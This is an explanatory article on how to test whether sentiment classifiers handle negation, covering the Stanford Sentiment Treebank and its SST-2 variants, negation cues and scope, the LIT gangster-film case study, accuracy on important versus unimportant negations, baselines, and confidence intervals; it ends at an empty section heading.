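# Testing whether sentiment classifiers handle negation

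## The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, its classifiers and the effect of negation on sentiment

A sentiment classifier is a program that judges from a text whether its writer has a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of something. It takes a sentence such as "the action is stilted" and returns a label, in the simplest case "positive" or "negative". Because of negation, the classifier has to do more than look up good and bad words. In *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis*, Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues (2010) give the example of "I like this new Nokia model", which is favourable, and "I do not like this new Nokia model", which is unfavourable even though it contains every word of the first sentence.

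A sentiment classifier can score well overall while handling "not" badly, so negation needs its own tests. Classifiers are usually trained and tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences with human ratings. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced SST and compared several classifiers on it. A Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from single words and ignores their order, labelled 81.8% of the test sentences correctly. The paper's own network, which combines words step by step along the grammar of the sentence, reached 85.4%. *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that 1,832 SST sentences, about 15%, contain a negation word, so a classifier that mislabelled a third of them would lose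 only about five points of overall accuracy.

### How the treebank was made

Socher and colleagues started from 10,662 excerpts that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They ran the excerpts through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. The parser split about 1,100 excerpts into several sentences, which brought the total to 11,855. The resulting trees contain 215,154 distinct phrases, from single words to full sentences, and each one received ratings from three people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

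The raters moved a slider that started at neutral and had 25 positions between very negative and very positive. They saw the phrases in random order and without the surrounding sentence, so they rated each phrase on its words alone. Most raters stopped at one of the marked ticks, and few went to the extremes. Socher and colleagues therefore merged the positions into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive.

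SST is useful for studying negation because it labels phrases within a sentence as well as the whole sentence. In "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", the phrase "intelligent humor" has a positive label and the whole sentence has a negative one. The tree shows where between the two the sentiment changes. A dataset with one label per review would contain only the negative label.

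Many studies use the two-class version, SST-2, which merges the two positive classes, merges the two negative ones and drops neutral items, including about a fifth of the sentences. In a course notebook, Potts (2022), one of the treebank's creators, counts 3,610 positive, 3,310 negative and 1,624 neutral training sentences. Without neutral sentences, the development set, which researchers use to check a model before the final test, has 444 positive and 428 negative sentences, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 51%.

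| Version | Training items | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, full sentences | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| Two classes, full sentences | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Two classes, as GLUE distributes it | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |

### Phrases among the training items

The last row of the table affects what a negation test can prove. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks that became a standard benchmark, and most people who train a classifier on SST-2 today use the GLUE version. Its training data include phrases as well as full sentences, although Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) write in *GLUE* that they use only sentence-level labels. They count 67,000 training items, nearly ten times the number of training sentences. In *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the copy on the dataset and model host Hugging Face, the first training item is the fragment "hide new secretions from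 the parental units", and later items include "no apparent joy" and "of saucy".

Training on phrases predates GLUE. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) treats each labelled phrase inside a training sentence as a separate training item, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) trains on phrases and sentences but tests only on sentences. The number of items varies between versions. An OpenAI version hosted by Hugging Face has 76,961 labels with phrases included, and *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) reports 98,794 training items, apparently with repeated phrases left in. A classifier described as "trained on SST-2" may therefore have had anywhere from 6,920 to 98,794 training items, and anyone comparing two classifiers on negation should check how many each had.

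The GLUE version of the treebank may include "not good", or something very close to it, as a separate training example with its own label. For example, the Hugging Face data contains "is n't particularly funny", labelled negative. A classifier trained on this data could correctly label a new sentence containing those words because it learned a general rule about "n't" or because it memorized that phrase.

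Phrase labels help with negation. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compares two versions of the same classifier, one trained on 8,544 sentences and the other on 155,019 phrases. Accuracy on the five-class task rose from 53.0% to 55.1%, and on a separate set of difficult sentences the phrase-trained version did much better where negation was involved. This is what one would expect if labelled phrases teach a model how meanings combine, and *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) chose SST phrases as training material for that reason. But the phrase-trained version also had eighteen times as many labelled examples, including many more with "not", so the comparison can't show whether it learned a better rule for combining meanings or remembered more phrases.

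SST text follows an old convention for splitting words, so "isn't" appears as "is n't". Potts shows how to convert ordinary English into this form. A search for negated sentences has to look for "n't" as a separate token. Test sentences written by hand should follow the same convention, or the test will change the format as well as the negation.

### From BERT to a log-odds score

Many of the classifiers in published negation tests are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, which Facebook trained in 2019 with the same design and more text. Such a model first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. For each piece of a sentence, it computes a vector, a list of numbers, that depends on all the other pieces. To make a classifier, a researcher adds one small layer that turns the vector at the start of the input into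 two scores, *z*₊ for "positive" and *z*₋ for "negative". Fine-tuning then runs through the labelled SST items a few times, adjusting the weights of both the new layer and the original model after each small batch to make the correct labels more probable. This procedure has no separate step for negation, so the classifier learns how to handle "not" only from the unlabelled text and the labels.

The two scores become a probability through the softmax function:

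p(positive) = exp(*z*₊) / (exp(*z*₊) + exp(*z*₋))

The log-odds, ln(p(positive)/p(negative)), equal *z*₊ − *z*₋. The decision boundary is zero, so the classifier predicts "positive" when the log-odds are above zero and "negative" when they are below it.

In Hugging Face's *sst2 with predictions*, a classifier gave "hide new secretions from the parental units" a probability of 0.9979 for "negative" and 0.0021 for "positive", so the log-odds of "positive" are ln(0.0021/0.9979), or about −6.2. For "contains no wit, only labored gags", the probability of "negative" was 0.99975, which gives log-odds of about −8.3. The probabilities for the two sentences differ by less than 0.002, but the log-odds differ by about two, which is why tests that measure how far an edit moves a prediction often use log-odds.

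The log-odds measure the classifier's confidence in a label, not the strength of the opinion. The line about parental units has log-odds of −6.2, though few readers would call it savage. A mildly critical sentence can have very low log-odds if it closely resembles training items labeled negative.

### Cues and scope

A negation cue is the word or affix that expresses the negation. The most common cues are syntactic, which means they are separate words that belong to the grammar of the clause, such as "never" in "we never feel anything for these characters" and "no" in "no apparent joy". Affixal cues are parts of words: "excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" has two, and "pointless" ends in one. Lexical cues are nouns and verbs whose meaning includes a negative, such as "lack" in "a total lack of empathy". All of these examples are SST-2 training items with a negative label. Affixes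 need care, since "uninhibited performances" is praise, and the "dis" in "disappointments" doesn't negate anything, unlike the "dis" in "dishonest".

Words like "not" and "nothing" don't always negate what follows. Wiegand and colleagues cite "Not only is this phone expensive", where the "not" leaves the complaint intact. A review in SST-2 says that a plot "is nothing but boilerplate clichés", where "nothing but" means "only". A program that detects negation by searching for cue words will flag both.

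The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence whose meaning it negates. One training item, labelled positive, reads "proves once again he has n't lost his touch, bringing off a superb performance". The scope of "n't" is "lost his touch", which is negative by itself but positive once negated. "Superb performance" is outside the scope and keeps its positive meaning. A classifier that applied "n't" to every word after it would treat this praise as criticism. In another positive item, a film "does n't follow the stale, standard, connect-the-dots storyline", and all the harsh words are inside the scope.

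Early classifiers handled negation scope crudely. Wiegand and colleagues describe a method from 2002 that attached a "NOT" tag to every word between the negation cue and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" and "NOT like" became two unrelated features. The method barely improved on plain word counting. It tagged even words that carry no sentiment, and most tagged words appeared only once or twice in the training data. Later systems determined scope from the parse tree or from lists of words, such as "because", that end it. A fine-tuned BERT has no explicit scope rule, so a tester can only infer from its predictions which words it treats as negated.

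The scope of a negation is also distinct from its effect on the sentence's label. A cue can negate the words in its scope without changing the label if the rest of the sentence determines it. A negation counts as important only when removing it would change the correct label.

### A flip or a shift?

The simplest theory of what negation does to sentiment is that it changes the sign. If "clever" scores +2, "not clever" scores −2. This is the reversing hypothesis. A rival, the shifting hypothesis, has the cue move the score by a fixed amount towards the opposite pole. With *s* for the score of the phrase before negation and *C* for the constant, the two are:

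- Reversing: *s*(not *w*) = −*s*(*w*)
- Shifting: *s*(not *w*) = *s*(*w*) − sign(*s*(*w*)) × *C*

The two rules give scores of opposite sign for strong words. Suppose the scale runs from −0.5 to +0.5, the shift *C* is 0.26, and "terrible" scores −0.4. Reversing gives "not terrible" a score of +0.4, the level of a rave, while shifting gives it −0.14, which is still slightly unfavourable. For a mildly good word at +0.2, the rules give −0.2 and −0.06, both negative. English usage favours shifting for "terrible". Socher and colleagues point out that "The movie was not terrible" means only that the film was less bad than a terrible one, and Qian and colleagues hold that "not good" is negative while "not bad" is neutral.

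Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, tested both rules against the human ratings. They took all 2,261 pairs in the treebank where a common negation word joins directly with a phrase, and checked how well each rule predicts the negated phrase's rating from the rating of the phrase alone. They fitted the constants on 1,845 pairs and measured the average error on the other 416. The rating scale has a width of 1, and each of the five SST classes covers 0.2 of it.

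| Rule or model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversing | 0.148 |
| Shifting, one constant | 0.145 |
| Shifting, a constant for each negation word | 0.142 |
| Shifting, separate constants for positive and negative phrases | 0.142 |
| Shifting, a constant for each negation word and polarity | 0.139 |
| The same, plus memorised phrases | 0.122 |
| Network of Socher and colleagues, which uses the words of the phrase | 0.110 |
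| The same network, plus the human rating of the phrase | 0.106 |

Reversing a phrase's rating and shifting it by a single constant give almost equal errors, about three quarters of a class. Using separate constants reduces the error slightly but reliably. "Is never" moves a rating by 0.26 on average, significantly more than "do not", and four of the five most frequent negation words affect positive phrases significantly differently from negative ones. Words outside the usual list of negators, such as "barely" and "unlikely", shift ratings by similar amounts, which makes it harder to distinguish negating a statement from weakening it. Zhu and colleagues mention similar variation in tweets, so the pattern is probably not limited to film reviews.

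The error drops sharply when the model has access to the words of the negated phrase as well as its score. The effect of "not" depends on the words that follow it. However, memorizing phrases is enough to achieve some of this gain. When Zhu and colleagues let the best shifting rule look up negated phrases from the training data, the error fell from 0.139 to 0.122, more than half of the way to the network's 0.110. Memorizing phrases such as "not very good" is useful on this data but doesn't help with new phrases.

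### What two labels do to a shifted sentence

With five classes, the labels can show that negation has moved "not terrible" from very negative to negative or neutral. SST-2 drops neutral phrases and has only two labels, so a negated phrase that raters judged neutral is missing from the training data, and one they judged slightly positive or slightly negative gets the same label as outright praise or outright abuse. In Potts's count, 81,658 of the 159,274 distinct training phrases and sentences are neutral, just over half. If Qian and colleagues are right about "not bad", many negated criticisms are among them.

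Among the first 100 training items that Hugging Face lists, 14 contain "not", "n't", "no", "never" or "nothing", and 11 of those 14 are labelled negative, compared with 51 of the full 100. The sample is small, but a classifier could learn from such items to treat "not" as a mildly negative word with the same effect in every sentence. This shortcut would give the right label for most of the 14 items but the wrong one for the positive phrase "has n't lost his touch".

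The lack of a neutral class also makes a test harder to mark. There is no correct two-class label for "The movie was not terrible". If the log-odds are −6 for "The movie was terrible" and −1 with "not" added, the classifier still outputs "negative" and has arguably behaved well, but a test that required "positive" would record a failure. A tester can fairly require the log-odds to rise. It is harder to say how far they should rise, because log-odds measure confidence, the raters' slider measured sentiment, and there is no fixed conversion between the two.

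To count as handling negation, a classifier should therefore do three things besides correctly labelling sentences that contain "not". First, its prediction should change in the right way when a negation is added or removed. Negating "a thrilling movie" should change the prediction from positive to negative, while negating "terrible" should make it less negative, though perhaps not positive. Second, the change should come from the words inside the negation's scope, so that praise elsewhere in the sentence still counts as positive. Third, the classifier should do this in sentences whose negated phrases it has not already seen labelled.

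## One BERT classifier tested in three steps

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the program of that name, LIT, with a short test of how a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. The test has three steps: measuring accuracy on sentences containing "not", making a salience map of one sentence, and making two edits to that sentence. LIT is a free tool from Google Research that runs in a web browser. A user loads a model and a dataset, searches the sentences in a table, and sees the model's predictions and its accuracy on any selection. The user can also edit a sentence and get a new prediction at once.

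The case study was meant to show what LIT can do, so it is only two paragraphs long and far from a full evaluation, but it is small enough to work through by hand. A later version leaves out one of the two edits, the one that provides the strongest evidence against a simple explanation of the results.

### The published case study

Tenney and colleagues searched the SST development set for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which their classifier labelled correctly. They called this surprising and asked whether the model was "truly robust". The doubt is reasonable because a classifier can label a negated sentence correctly without using the negation, and a perfect score doesn't show how often that happened.

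They then looked at one of the 56, the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map gives each word a score meant to show its influence on the prediction. "Not" and "ultimate" stood out, which are the words a person would pick. But the map doesn't show how the classifier combined them. "Not" might have changed the effect of "ultimate", or the two words might have independently moved the score in opposite directions, with "not" having the larger effect.

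The appendix of the same paper gives a good reason for caution about such maps. It compares two SST classifiers on one sentence. Their salience maps highlight the same words, but only one classifier gives the right label. A map can be more informative when it exposes an obvious mistake. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Google's announcement of the program, Wexler and Tenney (2020) show a wrong prediction in which "laughable" seems to have raised the positive score.

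To check what the map suggested, Tenney and colleagues edited the sentence in two ways. Removing "not" left "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier rated strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" gave "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie", which it rated mildly positive.

Both results are sensible, though "not the worst", like "not terrible", has no clearly correct positive or negative label, and a mildly negative score would also have been defensible. Tenney and colleagues describe the two predictions as "strongly" and "mildly" positive but don't give probabilities, so a reader can't calculate how much each edit changed the log-odds. They also edited only one of the 56 sentences.

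### A later version with different numbers

PAIR, one of the Google teams behind LIT, later published a tutorial based on the case study, *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, on the tool's website. In the tutorial, the search for "not" finds 67 sentences instead of 56, and the classifier gets 61 of them (91%) right. The example is the same gangster film. "Not" and "ultimate" again stand out, and removing "not" again produces a strongly positive prediction. The tutorial omits the "worst" edit. PAIR concludes that the model "handles negation correctly", both in aggregate and in a specific instance.

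That conclusion is too strong. To support the aggregate claim, PAIR points out that 91% is slightly higher than the model's accuracy on the whole development set. But sentences with "not" could be easier to label, for example if most of them are negative. The six errors would be more informative than this comparison, because a classifier that had learned only to associate "not" with negative sentiment would make its mistakes mainly on positive sentences. LIT has a table of true against predicted labels that would show this in a few clicks, but the tutorial doesn't examine the errors. Its specific instance is a sentence that the classifier labeled correctly.

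Neither version explains why the numbers differ, and the related documents don't either. Tenney and colleagues give the same figures in their preprint and in the version published at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, so the change did not come from a correction before publication. PAIR's *UI Guide*, on the same website as the tutorial, still gives the older account, with 56 sentences, 100% accuracy and both edits. In *Deploying Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) Demo on Google Cloud Platform*, a walkthrough that Google last updated in September 2024, Panigrahi and Ye also use 56 sentences, but they describe the accuracy only as high and make no edits.

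One possible cause is the search. According to the guide, LIT's table accepts plain text or regular expressions, which are patterns that can match whole words only. A plain search for "not" may also match longer words that contain it, such as "nothing" and "another", but the guide doesn't specify this.

The model may also have changed. Tenney and colleagues call theirs "our BERT model" and don't give its size. PAIR's *Demos* links the tutorial to an online demonstration with BERT models of several sizes. PAIR's *Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the introductory page for the code, describes the default as a "small BERT-based model", and an early version of that page gives instructions for training one called BERT-tiny in under five minutes. A smaller model could well make more mistakes, but PAIR doesn't say which model produced the 91%.

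A different model can't explain the eleven extra sentences, because the number of sentences containing "not" doesn't depend on the model. A broader search could explain them, but it doesn't explain the errors well. If the 67 sentences include the original 56 and the model is the same, all six errors must be among the eleven additions. At an error rate of about one in ten, roughly what the tutorial implies for the whole development set, six or more errors in eleven sentences would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The additions might be unusually hard, but more probably both the search and the model changed. That is an inference from the numbers, and no document confirms it. Both percentages come from small samples, so either could be several points away from the accuracy on a larger set.

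### Three shallow strategies

There are at least three ways a classifier could get many of these sentences right without working out how "not" affects the words in its scope.

A classifier could ignore negation and rely on the other words, which works when the negation is unimportant. In "It's a dull, ugly film that I will not remember", the words "dull" and "ugly" are enough, and the review would still be negative without "not". Such a classifier should give nearly the same prediction with or without the word. In the case study, removing "not" from the gangster sentence changed the prediction from negative to strongly positive, so the classifier was not ignoring the word there. It could still have ignored it in some of the other 55 sentences.

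The classifier could treat "not" as a negative word with the same effect everywhere, a shortcut that the training labels seem to encourage. This gives the right answer when "not" comes before a mildly favourable word, and for any criticism that contains "not". It gives the wrong answer when "not" negates something bad.

Or the classifier could memorise short phrases. The labelled fragments in the SST-2 training data on Hugging Face include "'s never dull and always looks good", labelled positive, and "neither light nor magical enough to bring off this kind of whimsy", labelled negative. A classifier that had stored "never dull" as a favourable phrase would classify it correctly in a new review, but might misclassify "never sluggish".

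### The edit that the tutorial leaves out

The second strategy is easy to test with arithmetic. An additive classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights to get the log-odds. Naive Bayes does essentially this, then adds a constant. BERT's design allows much more than this, but a BERT classifier could still have learned to treat "not" as if it had a fixed weight.

Suppose that "ultimate" has a weight of +2, "worst" −4 and "not" −3, and that every other word has a weight of 0. The original sentence then scores −3 + 2 = −1, and without "not" it scores +2, so the classifier correctly labels the first version negative and the second positive. A salience map would probably highlight "not" and "ultimate", because they are the only words in the sentence with nonzero weights. So this classifier would reproduce everything in the tutorial's example, even though "not" doesn't change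 how it scores "ultimate" or any other word.

The "worst" edit, "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie", scores −3 − 4 = −7, the lowest of the three, but the real classifier gave it a mildly positive prediction.

The table compares the published results with three invented classifiers. The one that ignores negation uses the same weights for "ultimate" and "worst" but gives "not" a weight of 0. The one that memorises phrases also uses these three weights, but adds −3 for each "not the ultimate" and +5 for each "not the worst".

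| Sentence | BERT in the case study | Ignores negation | Additive, "not" = −3 | Memorises phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Negative | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Strongly positive | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Mildly positive | −4 | −7 | +1 |
| It's the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Not reported | −4 | −4 | −4 |

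Choosing better weights wouldn't rescue the additive classifier. Write *L* for the log-odds of a sentence and *w* for the weight of a word. The two sentences with "not" differ in one word only, so when one score is subtracted from the other, everything else cancels, including "not" and any constant:

*L*(not the worst) − *L*(not the ultimate) = *w*(worst) − *w*(ultimate)

If "worst" has a lower weight than "ultimate", the right-hand side is below zero, so "not the worst" must score lower than "not the ultimate". The weight of "not" makes no difference, because it shifts both scores equally. The BERT classifier put them in the opposite order, with "not the ultimate" below the decision boundary and "not the worst" above it. An additive classifier can do that only if it scores "worst" above "ultimate".

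No sensible sentiment classifier should score "worst" above "ultimate", but the case study doesn't rule this out, because Tenney and colleagues don't report a prediction for "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie." Suppose the log-odds for their three sentences were −1, +2 and +1. To match the first two, an additive classifier needs a weight of −3 for "not". To match the third, it would then have to give the unreported sentence +4, which is higher than the +2 for the "ultimate" sentence. Running the unreported sentence through the classifier would take a few seconds and would settle the question.

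The tutorial omits the only edit in the original study that gives evidence against the classifier treating "not" as just a negative word. Removing "not" shows that the word matters to the prediction, but it can't show whether the effect depends on what "not" is attached to. Testing that requires keeping "not" in place and changing the word it negates.

Memorised phrases could still explain the results of both edits. The last column of the table matches all three published predictions using two stored phrases and no general rule. "Not the worst" is common enough that it could have appeared in the SST training items, or in the much larger body of text used to train BERT before fine-tuning. The invented classifier would fail on a phrase it hadn't stored. If "weakest" had a weight of −3, it would give −3 to both "the weakest gangster movie" and "not the weakest gangster movie". A tester can search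 the SST training items for the exact phrase before using it in an edit, and choose less familiar wording if it is there. Searching BERT's earlier training text is much harder, so trying the same edit with many different words is safer than relying on one phrase that seems unlikely to have occurred.

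## Selecting negated sentences and measuring accuracy on them

The edits to the gangster sentence tested only that sentence. Finding out how often a classifier gets negation right requires a score over many sentences. The usual method is to measure accuracy on the negated subset, which is the set of evaluation sentences that contain a negation cue. The tester chooses the cues, selects the sentences, sorts them by whether the negation affects the correct label, computes a score for each group, and compares the scores. The LIT case study left out the sorting, which can change the result a great deal.

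### Finding the negated sentences

A text search is the quickest way to select negated sentences, but it misses many. Both Tenney et al. and PAIR searched only for "not", which leaves out "no", "never", most affixes and, in SST's spelling, "n't". Searching for affixes doesn't work well, because words beginning with "un" or "in" include "under" and "interesting". A longer list of cue words finds more sentences, but it still flags "not only" and "nothing but".

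Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, trained a cue detector instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on stories by Arthur Conan Doyle in which annotators had marked the negation cues. The detector tags each word as the beginning of a cue, the continuation of a cue, or neither. In "no longer", for example, "no" begins the cue and "longer" continues it. On test sentences from the same stories, 93.3% of the cues it marked were real, and it found 94.3% of the real cues.

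The detector found negation in 263 of the 872 sentences (30%) in the SST-2 development set, roughly four times as many as either search for "not" found.

Hossain and colleagues also ran the detector on all 70,042 items in SST-2 and found negation in only 16.0%, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in ordinary English. They conclude that SST-2 has too little negation. But most of those items are phrases from the training data, and a three-word phrase is less likely to contain a "not" than a full sentence. The development set contains only full sentences, and 30% of them contain negation, which is about the top of the range for ordinary English. The shortage therefore affects training on SST-2 more than testing with it.

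The detector will make some mistakes on film reviews, because their language differs from Conan Doyle's. False alarms do little harm, because someone has to read the selected sentences anyway. Missed cues are worse, because those sentences end up unread in the group "without negation". If the detector finds 94.3% of negated sentences, about 16 of them are in the wrong group. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (Hossain and Blanco, 2022) reports that a similar detector missed the "il-" in "illegal". A tester can catch the most common misses by searching the remaining 609 sentences for a short list of cue words.

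### Sorting sentences by whether the negation matters

A person decides whether a negation is important by deleting the cue, repairing the grammar if necessary, and judging whether the sentence should keep the same label. In the SST-2 training sentence "believability was n't one of the film 's virtues", which Hugging Face lists as negative, deleting "n't" turns the criticism into praise, so the negation is important. Another negative sentence begins "it might not be 1970s animation" and goes on to complain of bad writing. It would still be negative without the "not", so that negation is not important.

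Hossain and colleagues read all 263 negated development sentences and judged 63% of the negations unimportant. They also separated syntactic cues, such as "not" and "never", from affixal ones, such as "un-" and "-less". The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages, assuming each sentence counts once.

| Type of cue | Sentences | Important | Share important |
|---|---|---|---|
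| Syntactic | 189 | 80 | 42.3% |
| Affixal | 74 | 17 | 23% |
| Both | 263 | 97 | 37% |

The difference between the two types is probably too large to be due to sampling error. Affixes often occur in words that have little to do with the reviewer's verdict. One reviewer recommends a film to "anyone unfamiliar with" the religious practices it shows, and the review would be just as favourable with "familiar" in place of "unfamiliar".

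Even an important affixal negation is a weak test of whether a classifier handles negation. "Makes for a pretty unpleasant viewing experience" would be positive without the "un-", but a classifier could have learned "unpleasant" as a negative word without learning what the prefix does. The 80 sentences with an important syntactic negation are therefore the most useful part of the development set for this test.

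Some sentences are hard to sort. A favourable training sentence calls a film a silly comedy that "would be forgettable if it were n't such a clever adaptation". Without "n't", it makes little sense, so its correct label is unclear. Others would become neutral without the cue, and SST-2 has no neutral label. Hossain and colleagues don't say how often two readers would make the same judgement. A careful tester would have two people sort the sentences independently and put those they disagree on in a separate group.

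Nobody has to start from nothing, however. Hossain and colleagues published both the detector and their annotations in *negation and nlu*, a code repository.

### RoBERTa's scores on each group

Hossain and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2 and measured its macro F1 on each group. This score combines precision and recall. For the label "negative", precision is the share of the classifier's "negative" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the negative sentences that it finds. The F1 of the label is

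F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "negative" and "positive", so both labels count equally even if one is much rarer.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sentences are negative and a classifier always predicts "negative". Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, is only 0.44. For "negative", its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For "positive", its F1 is 0 because it never predicts that label. A classifier that always predicts the same label can't have a macro F1 above 0.5, whatever the mix of labels.

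| Development sentences | Number | RoBERTa's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without negation | 609 | 0.94 |
| With negation | 263 | 0.93 |
| Unimportant negation | 166 | 0.95 |
| Important negation | 97 | 0.86 |

The classifier's weakness appears only when the negated sentences are sorted by whether it can ignore the negation and still classify them correctly. It can do so for nearly two thirds of them, and it does very well on those, so the first two rows show little effect from negation.

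Hossain and colleagues found a larger drop on the other tasks where they could compare important and unimportant negations. In QNLI, a GLUE task in which a model decides whether a text answers a question, they judged 97.7% of negations unimportant, and RoBERTa scored 0.92 on unimportant negations but 0.67 on important ones. SST-2 gives a classifier more important negations to learn from, which may be why the drop is smaller, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. These scores are also from a 2019 model and don't show how well newer ones would do.

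In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019), Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal ran four kinds of classifier, including BERT, on six sentiment datasets and collected the sentences that all four got wrong. They then compared the negated sentences in this collection with negated sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

No particular cue was harder than the others. The average distance between the cue and the word it negated was nearly the same, at 2.5 words in correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in misclassified ones. The cue negated a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", in 3% of the correctly classified sentences and 8% of the misclassified ones.

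The large difference was in what they call irrelevant negation, where the words that carry the sentiment are outside the negation cue's scope. Irrelevant negation occurred in 80% of the correctly classified sentences but only 25% of the misclassified ones. They take this as a sign that classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

The percentages are shares of the sentences the classifiers got right or wrong, so calculating the accuracy on each kind of negation also requires the overall error rate. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 negated sentences correctly and the same percentages apply. Then negation is irrelevant in 720 of the sentences it labels correctly and 25 of the 100 it labels incorrectly, so its accuracy on sentences with irrelevant negation is 97%. It labels 180 of the other 255 sentences correctly, an accuracy of 71%.

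This agrees with the drop that Hossain and colleagues found, but neither result proves that the classifiers ignore negation. A classifier that accounts for negation but sometimes applies "not" to the wrong words would also do worse where the negation affected the sentiment. The collected sentences are also difficult in other ways. In the published data, Barnes (2019) tags one sentence, about a film that "wo n't bust your gut", as idiom and sarcasm as well as negation, so the error may be unrelated to the "n't".

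### What simple strategies would score

Accuracy on negated sentences is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a classifier that ignores negation but is otherwise perfect. This classifier labels each sentence as if the cue weren't there, so it gets all 166 unimportant cases right and all 97 important ones wrong. Its accuracy is 63% on the negated subset but 89% on the whole development set, so a classifier could have a respectable overall score while ignoring negation.

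RoBERTa scores 0.86 on important negations, so it can't be using this strategy, which would score zero there. It also can't be answering "negative" every time it sees a cue, because a constant answer would score at most 0.5.

Accuracy on the negated subset alone wouldn't rule out that a classifier always answers "negative". Such a classifier scores only 49% on the whole development set, which is almost evenly split between positive and negative sentences. On the negated subset, its accuracy equals the share of sentences labeled negative, which Hossain and colleagues don't report.

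The training data give a rough idea of this share. Among the first 100 items that Hugging Face lists, 14 contain common negation cues, and 11 of those are negative. Hugging Face also has a few full sentences from the training set, and four of the five with such cues are negative. Together, that is 15 of 19, or 79%, but with so few items the true share could easily be anywhere from 57% to 91%. At the top of that range, a classifier that always answers "negative" would match the 91% accuracy that PAIR reports for its model on sentences with "not". Anyone with the selected sentences can count the labels in a few seconds and should report the share of negatives beside the accuracy.

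An additive classifier, which sums a weight for each word, is a stronger baseline. It can give "not" a negative weight and still label a sentence positive when the other words are favourable enough. A tester can train one, such as Naive Bayes, on the same data in a few minutes and score it on the same 97 sentences. If BERT scores no higher, its score is not evidence that it combines "not" with the words it negates.

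Splitting the important negations by label also helps, because a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of negative sentiment fails mainly on positive sentences, such as the one with "has n't lost his touch". If the rough count is about right, only around 20 of the 97 important cases are positive, and those are the best test of whether a classifier relies on this shortcut.

There is recent evidence that SST-2 classifiers use shortcuts of this kind, though with phrases instead of "not" alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, describes ten features for SST-2 as simple word searches. One labels a text negative if it contains any of six phrases, including "not enough", "not as" and "too much". A tester could check whether the positive sentences that the classifier gets wrong contain these phrases.

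### How certain a score is

Even a perfect score on 56 sentences leaves some doubt. If a classifier's true accuracy on such sentences is *a*, the probability that it gets 56 in a row right is *a*⁵⁶. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out any value of *a* that would make such a good result less than 2.5% likely. Its lower limit is therefore the solution of

*a*⁵⁶ = 0.025, or *a* = 0.025^(1/56) ≈ 0.936

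The true accuracy could be as low as about 94%. This estimate assumes that the sentences are a random sample of the kind of text the tester cares about, so it does not apply to tweets or product reviews.

When the classifier makes some errors, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the share of correct answers, *n* for the number of sentences and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

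In PAIR's tutorial, the classifier correctly labeled 61 of 67 sentences with "not", or 91%. The 95% confidence interval is 82% to 96%, so the classifier could mislabel anywhere from one in 25 such sentences to nearly one in five.

Both calculations treat every sentence as a test of negation, but most of the sentences don't test it. If 42% of the negations in the 56 sentences are important, the same share as for syntactic cues in general, only about 24 sentences test whether the classifier uses "not". The lower limit on accuracy for 24 correct out of 24 is 0.025^(1/24), or about 86%. The perfect score in the original case study is therefore compatible with the classifier getting about one in seven important negations wrong.

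The same formula gives the number of sentences a test needs. For the lower limit to reach 95%, a classifier has to get all of 72 important negations right. For 99%, it has to get about 370 right, far more than the 97 in the SST-2 development set. GLUE withholds the test set's labels, but the original treebank includes them. If negation is as common in the test set, its 1,821 two-class sentences should contain about 200 important negations, though someone would have to sort them by hand.

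The Wilson formula applies to accuracy but not to macro F1, for which a tester can use the bootstrap. The tester draws 97 sentences at random from the 97, allowing repeats, computes the score, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores give an approximate interval.

### Comparing negated sentences with the rest

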